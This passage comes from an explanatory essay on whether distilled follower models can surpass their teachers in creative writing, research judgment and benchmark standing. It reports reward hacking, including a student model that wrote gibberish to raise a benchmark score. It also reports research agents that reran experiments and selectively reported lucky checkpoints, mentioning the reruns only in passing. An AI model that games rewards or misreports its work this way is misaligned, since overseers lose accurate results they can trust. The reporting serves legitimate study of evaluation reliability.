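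Real criteria rarely separate answers so cleanly, and the benefit disappears if one bias, such as a preference for confident writing, affects all nine verdicts. The criteria also have to include the decision that matters, and easier points must not make up for getting it wrong. This may be why the best method in Gunjal and colleagues' main experiment gave the judge the whole rubric but asked for a single overall rating. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* likewise found that scoring the list as a whole recovered nearly 40 percent of the lost consensus score.

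Narrow criteria for a legal memo could cover whether the cited statute is still in force, whether the filing deadline is right and whether the memo mentions the main precedent against the client. A grader with the right documents could check each of these without being able to write the memo. Whether the client should settle is harder to divide into such criteria, because it depends on how all those points weigh against each other. A grader that weighs them badly will pass the mistake on to its student.

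## Creative writing and chat, where preferences stand in for a check

A short story is even harder to divide into criteria than a legal memo. As Surge AI points out, a checklist can confirm that a poem has eight lines and is about the moon, but meeting those criteria is almost no evidence that the poem is good. Developers therefore ask people which of two pieces they prefer, and train a model to predict their choices.

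In July 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2, an open model that outscored leading closed models on several creative-writing tests. This result is unexpected if students can overtake their teachers only where a good checker exists, because followers should then be furthest behind in creative writing.

### Turning preferences into a score

A preference reward model reads a response and returns a number, r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, converts the numbers for two responses into the probability that a reader will prefer the first:

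P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If story A scores 2 and story B scores 1, the predicted chance that a reader prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73 percent. Training minimizes −log P, where P is the predicted chance of the choice the reader made. That loss is 0.31 if the reader chose A and 1.31 if the reader chose B, so surprising choices change the model more. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change none of them. The scores can therefore be used to predict which story readers would prefer, but they don't measure whether a story is good.

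Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) trained the reward models in *LitBench* on 43,827 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people respond to writing prompts and readers vote on the results. They used a pair only if the vote totals differed by at least 25 percent and the winner had been posted later, so that extra time online couldn't explain its lead. The longer story won in 65 percent of the pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. A reward model trained without this step mostly picked the longer story.

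The paper's best reward model, with 8 billion weights, agreed with readers on 78 percent of 2,480 newer story pairs. The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on 73 percent, and an untrained Llama model with 8 billion weights agreed on 58 percent. Picking the better story 78 percent of the time corresponds to an accept ratio of about 3.5.

The reward model did much worse on stories written by AI. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked people to compare the ones the reward model ranked best and worst. People preferred the top-ranked story only 56.4 percent of the time. On four of five other sets of writing comparisons, many of them involving AI text, the model's accuracy was within 4 percentage points of chance. These lower figures are the relevant ones for training because a student model's drafts are also AI text.

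### How Kimi K2 judged its own drafts

Moonshot used K2 to judge its own responses to open-ended prompts. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model first learned to judge from public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, it wrote several responses to each prompt and compared them in pairs, and the resulting ranking determined the reward.

The critic judged responses using rubrics, few of which had much to do with literature. The main criteria were clarity, engaging conversation and an objective tone. Two other rubrics, meant to prevent reward hacking, barred responses from opening with a compliment to the user or explaining why they were good. Moonshot's staff wrote more rubrics for particular kinds of prompts.

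Moonshot also tried to ground the critic's judgments in checkable answers by training it, throughout reinforcement learning, on K2's attempts at problems with verifiable solutions. The answer key would show, for example, if the critic had preferred a wrong solution to a right one. Moonshot argues that the improved judgment carries over to subjective tasks.

This is plausible for faults that both kinds of task share. A critic trained to detect contradictions in a proof may also detect when a character who has died is alive in the next scene. But training against an answer key can't teach it to recognize a sentimental ending. The technical report doesn't compare critics trained with and without this step, so it is unclear how much the step helped.

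Moonshot also penalized responses that exceeded a length limit, which removed one easy way to please a judge. Early in training, it used a high temperature to make K2 try varied approaches, then lowered it. These precautions were sensible because reward hacking had spoiled most attempts to train models with model judges, as Breunig (2025) points out in *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better*. Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics may make K2 sound more certain than it should.

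### K2 against the closed models of 2025

Arena Hard, the chat benchmark on which Llama-Nemotron Ultra trailed its teacher, has a separate section for creative writing. Kimi K2's win rate there was 85.0 percent, against 72.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 68.5 for Claude Opus 4 and 61.5 for GPT-4.1. On the benchmark's other hard prompts, K2 scored 54.5 and Opus 59.7. All the models ran without extended reasoning. *Kimi K2*, a LessWrong post from the time, also puts K2 ahead of OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus on two other writing tests, EQ-Bench and Lech Mazur's short-story benchmark.

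This is the reverse of what the claim predicts, but Arena Hard and EQ-Bench both use models as judges. The best human evidence from that month was the LMSYS Arena, where people compare two anonymous responses and vote. K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models after more than 3,000 votes. That is a strong result, but the votes covered all kinds of prompts, not just creative ones.

K2 also has no known teacher. Moonshot says it used its own earlier models to write training responses and does not name any outside model. K2's scores can therefore show that it overtook the leading models on a test, but not that a student overtook its teacher.

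### What the judges reward

Model judges do reasonably well on ordinary chat. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an earlier finding that strong judges agreed with people over 80 percent of the time. They do far worse on creative writing. When Surge AI, which sells human evaluations, compared EQ-Bench's Claude-based grader with expert writers, the two agreed as little as 43 percent of the time, which is below the 50 percent expected by chance.

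One of Surge's prompts asked for a story about moving from high school to college in the style of novelist Rita Mae Brown. A model that ranked second on EQ-Bench wrote a story with four metaphors in its first five sentences and an ending set years after college, when the narrator has a law degree and an ex-wife. Several writers unanimously preferred a response from Gemini 3 Flash, but the grader strongly preferred the first story on almost every criterion, including originality and avoiding clichés.

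Surge has a commercial interest in finding automatic graders unreliable, but other studies have reached similar conclusions. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a model's ratings of how surprising human-written stories were had essentially no correlation with people's ratings (0.01). *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found weak and inconsistent correlations between model and human ratings of marketing ideas. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked literature reviews written by people first, while a model judge rated those reviews 310 and GPT-5.2's 2,490.

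AI judges also favor their own writing, and later research linked this to how familiar the text is to them. This could distort tests of distillation that use such judges. A student that has copied Claude writes text that is likely to be familiar to a Claude judge, so its score might rise even if its stories are no better.

Human readers don't all want the same thing either. Ismayilzada (2025) compared five-sentence stories by 60 models and 60 people. Non-experts and model judges both rated the models' stories as more creative. Expert ratings mostly agreed with automated measures, which scored the models as less novel, surprising and diverse than the average human writer. Public votes may also reflect first impressions. Surge notes that Arena users often spend only a few seconds on a comparison. Willison recounts that the version of Llama 4 that topped the Arena in 2025 was not the one Meta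 released.

### Blind tests with professional writers

Surge's Hemingway-bench is the best available test of how follower models write. Its judges, who include screenwriters, poets and speechwriters, compare pairs of responses without knowing which model wrote them. The first round had over 5,000 comparisons. The judges found K2's business writing competent but its creative writing strained, citing phrases such as "prognosticative pastry." They were harsher on K2 than model judges had been, although by then K2 was competing with newer models such as Claude Opus 4.5.

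Moonshot's later models did better.

| Ranking | Top model | Best Moonshot model | Best OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge AI, spring 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1093 | Kimi K2.5, 1029 | GPT-5.2 Chat, 1029 |
| Surge AI, later in 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 1118 | Kimi K3, 1066 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 1061 |

These are Elo ratings, which use the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. If d is the difference between two ratings, the higher-rated model's expected share of wins is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). The writers would therefore prefer Fable 5 to Kimi K3 about 57 percent of the time. K3 tied for fourth place, and its 5-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is well within the margin of error.

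K3 was much further behind on sudo L7, Surge's test of engineering judgment, than in writing, so a follower can be close to the leaders in an unverifiable domain while far behind in a partially verifiable one. K3's standing in writing is similar to its overall standing. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that it scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59.

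However, preference votes make the gap between two models look small. Suppose half of all votes depend on personal taste and split evenly between the models. If the leader wins 57 percent of all votes, it wins 64 percent of the votes that depend on quality. Nobody knows what share of votes depends on taste, so a 57 percent win rate can't be compared directly with a gap between test scores.

### Training writers with reinforcement learning

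In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) trained models to write, mainly in Chinese, and had people compare some of the results. They first built two judges. One was an ordinary reward model trained on about 200,000 in-house preference pairs. The other read two responses, wrote a critique and scored each response out of 10.

To prepare the second judge, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet critique 1,000 pairs of texts, each in both orders. They kept the 500 pairs for which Claude agreed with the human preference both times, and trained the judge to copy those critiques. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching human preferences on other pairs.

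The student wrote a group of responses to each prompt. The program picked one at random as a reference, and the judge compared the rest with it. Each response that beat the reference earned +1, and the others earned −1. Because the reference was the student's recent work, the standard rose as the student improved.

| Model | WritingBench (public test) | In-house test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 6.89 | 1.23 |
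| Trained with the ordinary reward model | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Trained with the pairwise judge | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1, for comparison | 8.55 | 3.20 |

The student with the highest WritingBench score had started to write gibberish. Its responses were also 45 percent longer than those of the student trained with the pairwise judge, and contained seven times as much text explaining why they were good. The in-house test detected the problem using a reward model fitted to human preferences on the test prompts. Jia and colleagues found that the reward model's scores closely matched human judgments.

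They also used the pairwise judge to train a model that had already learned to write from examples. On 166 prompts, people rated its new responses better than its old ones 47 times, worse 13 times and about the same 106 times. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve writing without an answer key.

The pairwise judge achieved this even though it agreed with people on only 57.5 percent of creative-writing pairs, compared with 64.7 percent for the ordinary reward model. Evidently, a judge's accuracy on existing text doesn't show how reliable it will be when training can lead a student to exploit its weaknesses. The two students also learned through different algorithms, which may explain part of the difference.

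The pairwise judge also overtook its teacher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with people on 53.0 percent of the creative-writing pairs and 46.8 percent of a set of everyday writing, while the judge trained on Claude's critiques reached 57.5 and 54.8 percent. Judging fiction has no answer key, so human preferences were used instead, first to filter Claude's critiques and then as the reward. The comparison favors the student, because it had trained on Alibaba's preference data and Claude had not.

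#### Working backward from good writing

In *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, Wang, Que and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid both reinforcement learning and the limits of a teacher. They started with finished texts, including popular Reddit stories and classic literature. A Qwen model drafted a plan that could have led to each text, then revised the plan piece by piece, keeping changes that made the text more predictable. They trained an 8-billion-weight student, DeepWriter, on 20,000 of these plans and texts, plus about 17,000 reasoning examples distilled from other models.

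| Test | DeepWriter | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench-Write (very long texts) | 91.3 | 83.1 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| WritingBench, literature and arts | 70.6 | 77.9 | 59.4 | 79.4 |
| HelloBench, continuing a text | 87.5 | 87.6 | 88.3 | 93.2 |

DeepWriter beat Claude 3.5 on two of these tests and GPT-4o on one. But Claude 3.7 graded the first two tests and also came first on them, and GPT-4o graded the third. WritingBench also rewarded gibberish in Jia and colleagues' experiment. Without human readers, these scores are weak evidence that such a small model writes better than Claude 3.5. The method is still promising for followers because it imitates good human writing, which can be better than anything a teacher would produce.

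### Users as a source of reward

A company with many users can collect its own preference data. When someone asks its chatbot for a wedding toast, the company may be able to see whether they copy the toast, request a rewrite or give up. It can also show different versions to different users and compare their reactions. A follower that distills the company's model may copy the behavior these reactions produced, but it doesn't get the reactions.

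The number of comparisons matters because individual preferences are noisy. It takes about 2,400 comparisons to be reasonably sure that a 52 percent preference for one model isn't chance. Surge's first round had just over twice that many, spread across at least ten models. A service with millions of users could collect as many as Surge did in an afternoon.

In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert predicts that closed labs will use such feedback to pull ahead, perhaps by training on it directly. He calls this the first clear technical area where they can dominate open models. But he is thinking mainly of agents that help people with their jobs, and he offers a forecast, not data. He is also surprised that closed models' lead had not grown by mid-2026.

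The LitBench experiment is more direct evidence that readers' reactions are useful, because training on Reddit votes produced a small judge that was more accurate than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But those votes were public, and the Alibaba team had 200,000 preference pairs of its own. Followers therefore have some feedback to learn from, though the leaders have more of it on the tasks their users bring. Nobody outside the companies has measured how much that extra feedback helps.

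### Overtaking a teacher unnoticed

Some of the apparent difference between mathematics and fiction may come from how people measure progress. Suppose 20 of every 100 students surpass their teachers in each field. If tests detect 90 percent of the wins in mathematics and 10 percent of those in fiction, the published record will show 18 wins in mathematics and 2 in fiction. Poor tests can also register wins that never happened, as when gibberish received a high score.

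Even with better tests, someone would have to decide whose preferences count. A student might beat its teacher in a public vote but lose before a panel of novelists, and both results could be accurate. Most tests also score each response separately, and Gwern points out in *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* that they therefore don't penalize a lack of variety. A model could write one excellent story about a lighthouse keeper, give nearly the same story to everyone who asks, and score well every time.

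Measurement can't explain the whole difference, because the lack of a reliable check also harms training. Any reader could see that the student that learned to write gibberish had failed.

A blind comparison between a student and its known teacher would help separate the two explanations. This is feasible because expert readers largely agreed about the quality of prose and poetry in research cited by Fein and colleagues. But Jia and colleagues' human readers compared students only with earlier or differently trained versions, and Surge ranks models from companies that rarely disclose their teachers.

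## Research judgment, with and without a measurable goal

Scientists often come to agree about a piece of research once others have tried to build on it, whereas readers can disagree about a novel forever. But a researcher has to choose what to work on long before that agreement. Other parts of the job are much easier to score. For example, a researcher who wants a chatbot to lie less can try several training methods, count the lies after each and keep the method with the fewest, but can't tell from the count whether lying was the right problem to work on.

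In 2026 several teams tested AI models on research with and without a measurable goal. The models were good at raising a score and poor at judging which research was worth doing.

### Raising a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten faults in small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. The faults included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training.

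Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. It then posted the result where the other four could build on it. The score came from three to five benchmarks, and for each one a program computed

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

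The program then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third would score 43 percent, below the ordinary average of 63 percent. A method that left even one benchmark no better than before scored zero. The agents also had to avoid significantly lowering the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following.

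For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Using several benchmarks mattered, because agents that optimized for only one found methods that didn't generalize.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year of experience in AI safety research submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 percent. But the people got one try per idea and couldn't revise it, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues therefore take the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising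 methods for people to refine, not as a direct contest.

The agents could not train the small models on answers from Claude or any other larger model. Most of their methods used the small model's own writing, so the models improved without imitating a stronger model, although a stronger model designed the training.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 acted as the researcher for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet spent about 60 hours creating training data for the early version, which then scored 65 percent on an automated safety audit. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. This was a single run that measured only the ten faults, but it suggests that a model can improve a more capable one if it has a good way to measure the results.

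An earlier Anthropic project gave agents the problem of training a strong model on a weak model's labels, which Burns and colleagues had studied. On a chat dataset, the agents recovered 97 percent of the performance gap in 800 agent-hours, for about $18,000. In all these experiments, people had already chosen the problem and decided how to measure success.

### A measurable goal that needed a new idea

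Chen and colleagues' agents mostly adapted known techniques. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods were variations on one published approach. The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a technique (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's use of an AI chip) to develop a new way of training a language model after its initial training. The agents had no internet access.

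The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain over a strong existing method, but it slowed training. At similar running times, Sol achieved 15 percent of the gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

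Fable 5's result may understate what Anthropic's models can do. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic deliberately limited this model's abilities in frontier AI research.

Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the lucky ones. If a useless method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints," and its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Chen and colleagues found the same practice in 26 of their 1,601 attempts. A measurable goal therefore provides a reliable check only if someone controls for repeated tries.

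Newer models had trouble carrying out a good idea even when they didn't have to think of it. They had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments.

Epoch's test covers only one invention, a published success. Most human attempts at a new training method fail too, so the result doesn't show that a typical researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours would have done better. Still, it helps explain why Chen and colleagues' agents did so well. Their models had obvious faults with known remedies, and half-hour experiments let them try about 150 methods. When known remedies run out and experiments take more time or compute, an agent has to judge which ideas to test, even if the final score is objective.

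### A question with no score

Kirgis and colleagues removed the score altogether. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers, both submitted to the AI conference NeurIPS, for their research questions but not their findings. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how a model that makes predictions from tables of data could detect that the data had changed. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional GPU time and full web access.

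The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, on a scale of 1 to 6. One paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and the authors thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were poor, and moved on to less interesting claims. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data, found that none worked, and concluded that no such method could. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper on that question, called this conclusion "a huge leap." Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

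The agents' AI reviewers recognized many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents' self-review never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at doing it, and if so, their judgments could serve as a reward in training. However, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Such a reviewer would be useless for training because it would give every attempt the same score.

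Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced many of the same failures.

The models have since improved. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. But in November 2026, Hong tested six models on Epoch's own work for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

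### Choosing between proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured judgment separately from the ability to carry out a project. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, spending about ten minutes per proposal in all.

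Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53 percent of the time, about what guessing would produce. Agreement rose to 68 percent among preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. That left 92 pairs, and they estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the label on these pairs 77 percent of the time.

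Baig and colleagues asked leading models to pick the better proposal in each pair. The best, Fable 5, agreed with the label 60 percent of the time. Most of the others, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Those two models were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, so general ability is evidently not enough for this kind of judgment.

Part of Fable 5's problem was that it focused on how well each proposal answered the question used to generate it, although Baig and colleagues had told the judges not to. It was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Future models could probably learn to avoid this mistake.

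With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test can't reliably rank the models. It also can't show whether the preferred proposals would have led to better research, since nobody carried them out, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might sometimes have been right.

### Little for a follower to copy

A teacher that picks the better of two proposals 60 percent of the time at best has an accept ratio of about 1.5. If one proposal in twenty is excellent, filtering with that teacher would raise the excellent share from 5 percent to 7 percent. A human expert, who picks the better proposal 77 percent of the time, would raise it only to about 15 percent. These figures overstate how much filtering would help, because TASTE left out the pairs that researchers found hard to choose between.

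A follower that distilled such a teacher would get research judgment barely better than a coin toss. The follower may not even be behind, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 59 percent on TASTE, about the same as Fable 5. When Baig and colleagues added examples of the researchers' preferences to the prompt, Kimi K3 scored 66 percent and Fable 5 scored 59. This gap could be due to chance, and models given examples seemed to rely on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Still, these results show no sign of a lead that followers could close by copying.

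This makes research judgment unlike competition mathematics, where a strong teacher can bring a student to the point at which checking becomes productive. In research judgment, the teacher is weak enough that a student could pass it by getting modestly better, but the student lacks a source of truth to learn from.

Human experts are an obvious standard for judging research, but a noisy one. Kirgis and colleagues recount that when NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers, then measuring one against the other gives an accept ratio of about 3, meaning a committee was about three times as likely to accept a paper the other had accepted as one the other had rejected.

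Collecting more expert opinions would reduce noise but not the errors that experts share. Training on expert approval would reward an agent for any mistake that experts don't notice. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated alignment research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them.

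### Learning from what happened later

Some developers are already training models to propose research. *DeepInnovator* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a project that included Alibaba researchers, presents a framework for training models to generate novel and significant ideas, whereas earlier systems mostly relied on elaborate prompts. The reward for such training could depend on whether other scientists later cited the research, whether its results held up, or whether someone had correctly predicted them.

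#### Citations

Citations are plentiful and free to collect, but they take a year or more to accumulate. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) ranked 38 reinforcement learning papers by their average monthly citations over 15 months, then compared that ranking with a model's. It drew the papers from those with at least 20 citations, so the test covers only research that people noticed and can't show whether a model would recognize a complete failure.

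A developer can avoid waiting for citations by training on old papers. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), Tong and colleagues trained a judge to tell highly cited papers from less cited ones in the same field and period, then used it to reward a second model for its research ideas. These new ideas had no citations yet, so the second model was learning to satisfy the judge's prediction of future citations. It could do that by proposing fashionable topics, or benchmarks and surveys that many people will cite whether or not they learn much from them. Using old papers also risks leakage, because a model may have been trained on later articles that reveal which ones became famous.

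#### Replications

Replicating a study, or repeating it to see whether the result holds, is a better test of whether a finding is true than counting citations, but it can take months and cost as much as the original work. One student model for medicine needed 153,600 graded answers in a single training run. Grading that many research attempts with half-hour experiments like those of Chen and colleagues would take about 77,000 GPU-hours, roughly half of what Nvidia used in its ten-day run for Llama-Nemotron Ultra. If each attempt were a project the size of Epoch's, the total would be about 460 million GPU-hours.

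A student rewarded only for replicable results would learn to make safe claims. For example, the claim that larger models make fewer spelling mistakes would replicate every time but tell researchers nothing new. The reward would also need a measure of importance, which brings back the original problem of judging research without a measurable goal.

#### Forecasts

Before an experiment, a model can state the probability p that a method will work. Afterward, a program can compute the Brier score, where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure and a lower score is better:

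Brier score = (p − outcome)²

Under this rule, where lower scores are better, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a method has a 70 percent chance of working, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, while a forecast of 1 has 0.30. The forecast can be scored once the experiment ends, which could take half an hour or several months.

An agent that makes the forecast and runs the experiment could cheat by predicting failure and then testing the idea badly. Even without that incentive, the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study rejected their best hypotheses after weak tests. A student that chose its own questions could also stick to those with obvious answers. To prevent both problems, a developer would have to assign the questions and have someone other than the student run the experiments.

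The most encouraging evidence comes from comparisons of published results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of research ideas, each labeled with the idea that scored higher in experiments. Using a tool that searched for related papers, the trained model picked the winner in 77 percent of newer pairs, while frontier models without this training did no better than chance. On ideas about language processing, it was right 64.4 percent of the time, compared with 48.9 percent for human experts.

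So a model can learn some research judgment that its teachers lack if it has real outcomes to learn from. But these outcomes were benchmark scores, and predicting which of two methods will score higher doesn't establish whether either is worth developing. Chen and colleagues propose using such forecasters to decide which expensive experiments to run, a decision Epoch's agents also needed help with.

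Followers can collect published results as easily as leaders can, but papers seldom report failed ideas, which a forecaster also needs. A large AI company has a record of its own failed experiments, and a follower can't obtain that record by distilling the company's models. The follower would have to run experiments and keep its own record.

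## Chinese open-weight models against the frontier, domain by domain

If student models can overtake their teachers only where a good checker exists, they should be close to the frontier in mathematics and code and well behind it in professional work. The leading Chinese open-weight models are a useful test because anyone can download and examine them, and because Anthropic has accused several of their makers of distilling Claude on a large scale. Their results only partly fit this prediction. In late 2026 the best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, roughly matched leading American models on tests of office work but trailed them badly on some scientific tasks that a program can grade.

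### The overall lag

Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and 7 points.

An open model's lag is the time since a closed model first reached its score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out in April, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier. But Epoch's error range for K2.6 is 148 to 159, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the average lag of several models is more reliable than the lag of any one.

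Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives newer figures on a different scale, the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. This lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so it was 64 days on November 4, when Moonshot published the weights, and 52 days on October 23, when it began selling access to the model. Among the earlier open models that Raschka lists, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out, Kimi K3 was 95 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

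Gaps in points change just as quickly. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) notes that K3.1 Pro scored 55 at its release on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis' other main scale. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 53. K3.1 Pro's release cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3. According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), the gap was back to 11 or 12 points by December 4, after the release of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models Hong lists at the top of Epoch's index.

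#### Why the indexes disagree

The measured lag depends as much on the choice of benchmarks as on the date. In July, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) put Kimi K3's lag at 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's index, using a preliminary score. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58 percent of the Intelligence Index. The 35 benchmarks Moonshot published were even more favorable to K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. Of the 35, 24 tested agents or vision, and scaling01 judged that none seriously tested mathematics.

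Epoch's index avoids weights chosen by hand. It fits one formula to all the results at once:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (c − d)))

Here c is the model's capability, d is the capability at which a model would score 50 percent on the benchmark, and s is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. Suppose two models have capabilities of 150 and 158, and d is 150. The weaker model's expected score is 50 percent. The stronger model's is 69 percent if s is 0.1 and 92 percent if s is 0.3.

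The same difference in ability therefore produces a gap of 19 points on one benchmark and 42 on another, so a bigger gap in raw scores doesn't necessarily mean a follower is further behind in that field. The index can't show whether a follower is further behind in some fields than in others either, because it gives each model a single capability score for all fields.

### Where Kimi K3.1 Pro leads and trails

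*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) collects scores for K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5, which then led the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis ran some of the tests. Moonshot reported the others, combining its own results with published ones, so the two models may have run under different conditions.

| Test | What it measures | Reported by | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 |
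|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA | Tasks in business software | Artificial Analysis | 73 | 70 |
| GDP.pdf | Reasoning about professional documents | Artificial Analysis | 31 | 26 |
| GDPval-AA (Elo rating) | Professional work | Artificial Analysis | 1,846 | 1,866 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | Artificial Analysis | 52 | 61 |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | Artificial Analysis | 25 | 32 |
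| OfficeQA Pro v2 | Calculations from financial documents | Moonshot | 64.4 | 62.2 |
| SWE-Marathon | Long coding projects | Moonshot | 51.7 | 46.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | Moonshot | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Scientific computing | Moonshot | 38.1 | 63.3 |

Verifiability explains these results poorly. Kimi trails by the most percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt and Terminal-Bench Science, all of which a program can grade against known answers or tests. The hardest test in the table to check is probably GDPval-AA, which rates models by comparing their finished work. Opus would beat Kimi on it only about 53 percent of the time.

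Mathematics has a similar split between familiar problems and very hard ones. Chinese models reached gold-medal level on olympiad problems within months of Google. But on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems that Epoch can also grade automatically, Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. By that measure, K3 was further behind in advanced mathematics than overall.

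The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found another large gap on ARC-AGI-2, whose visual puzzles have exact answers and require a model to work out an unstated rule from a few examples. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46 percent, compared with 63 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 79 for GPT-5.5, which was released within a day of DeepSeek's model. CAISI's scores for the two American models were about 6 points lower than the official ones, so comparing a follower's score from one tester with a leader's from another would be misleading.

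#### Facts

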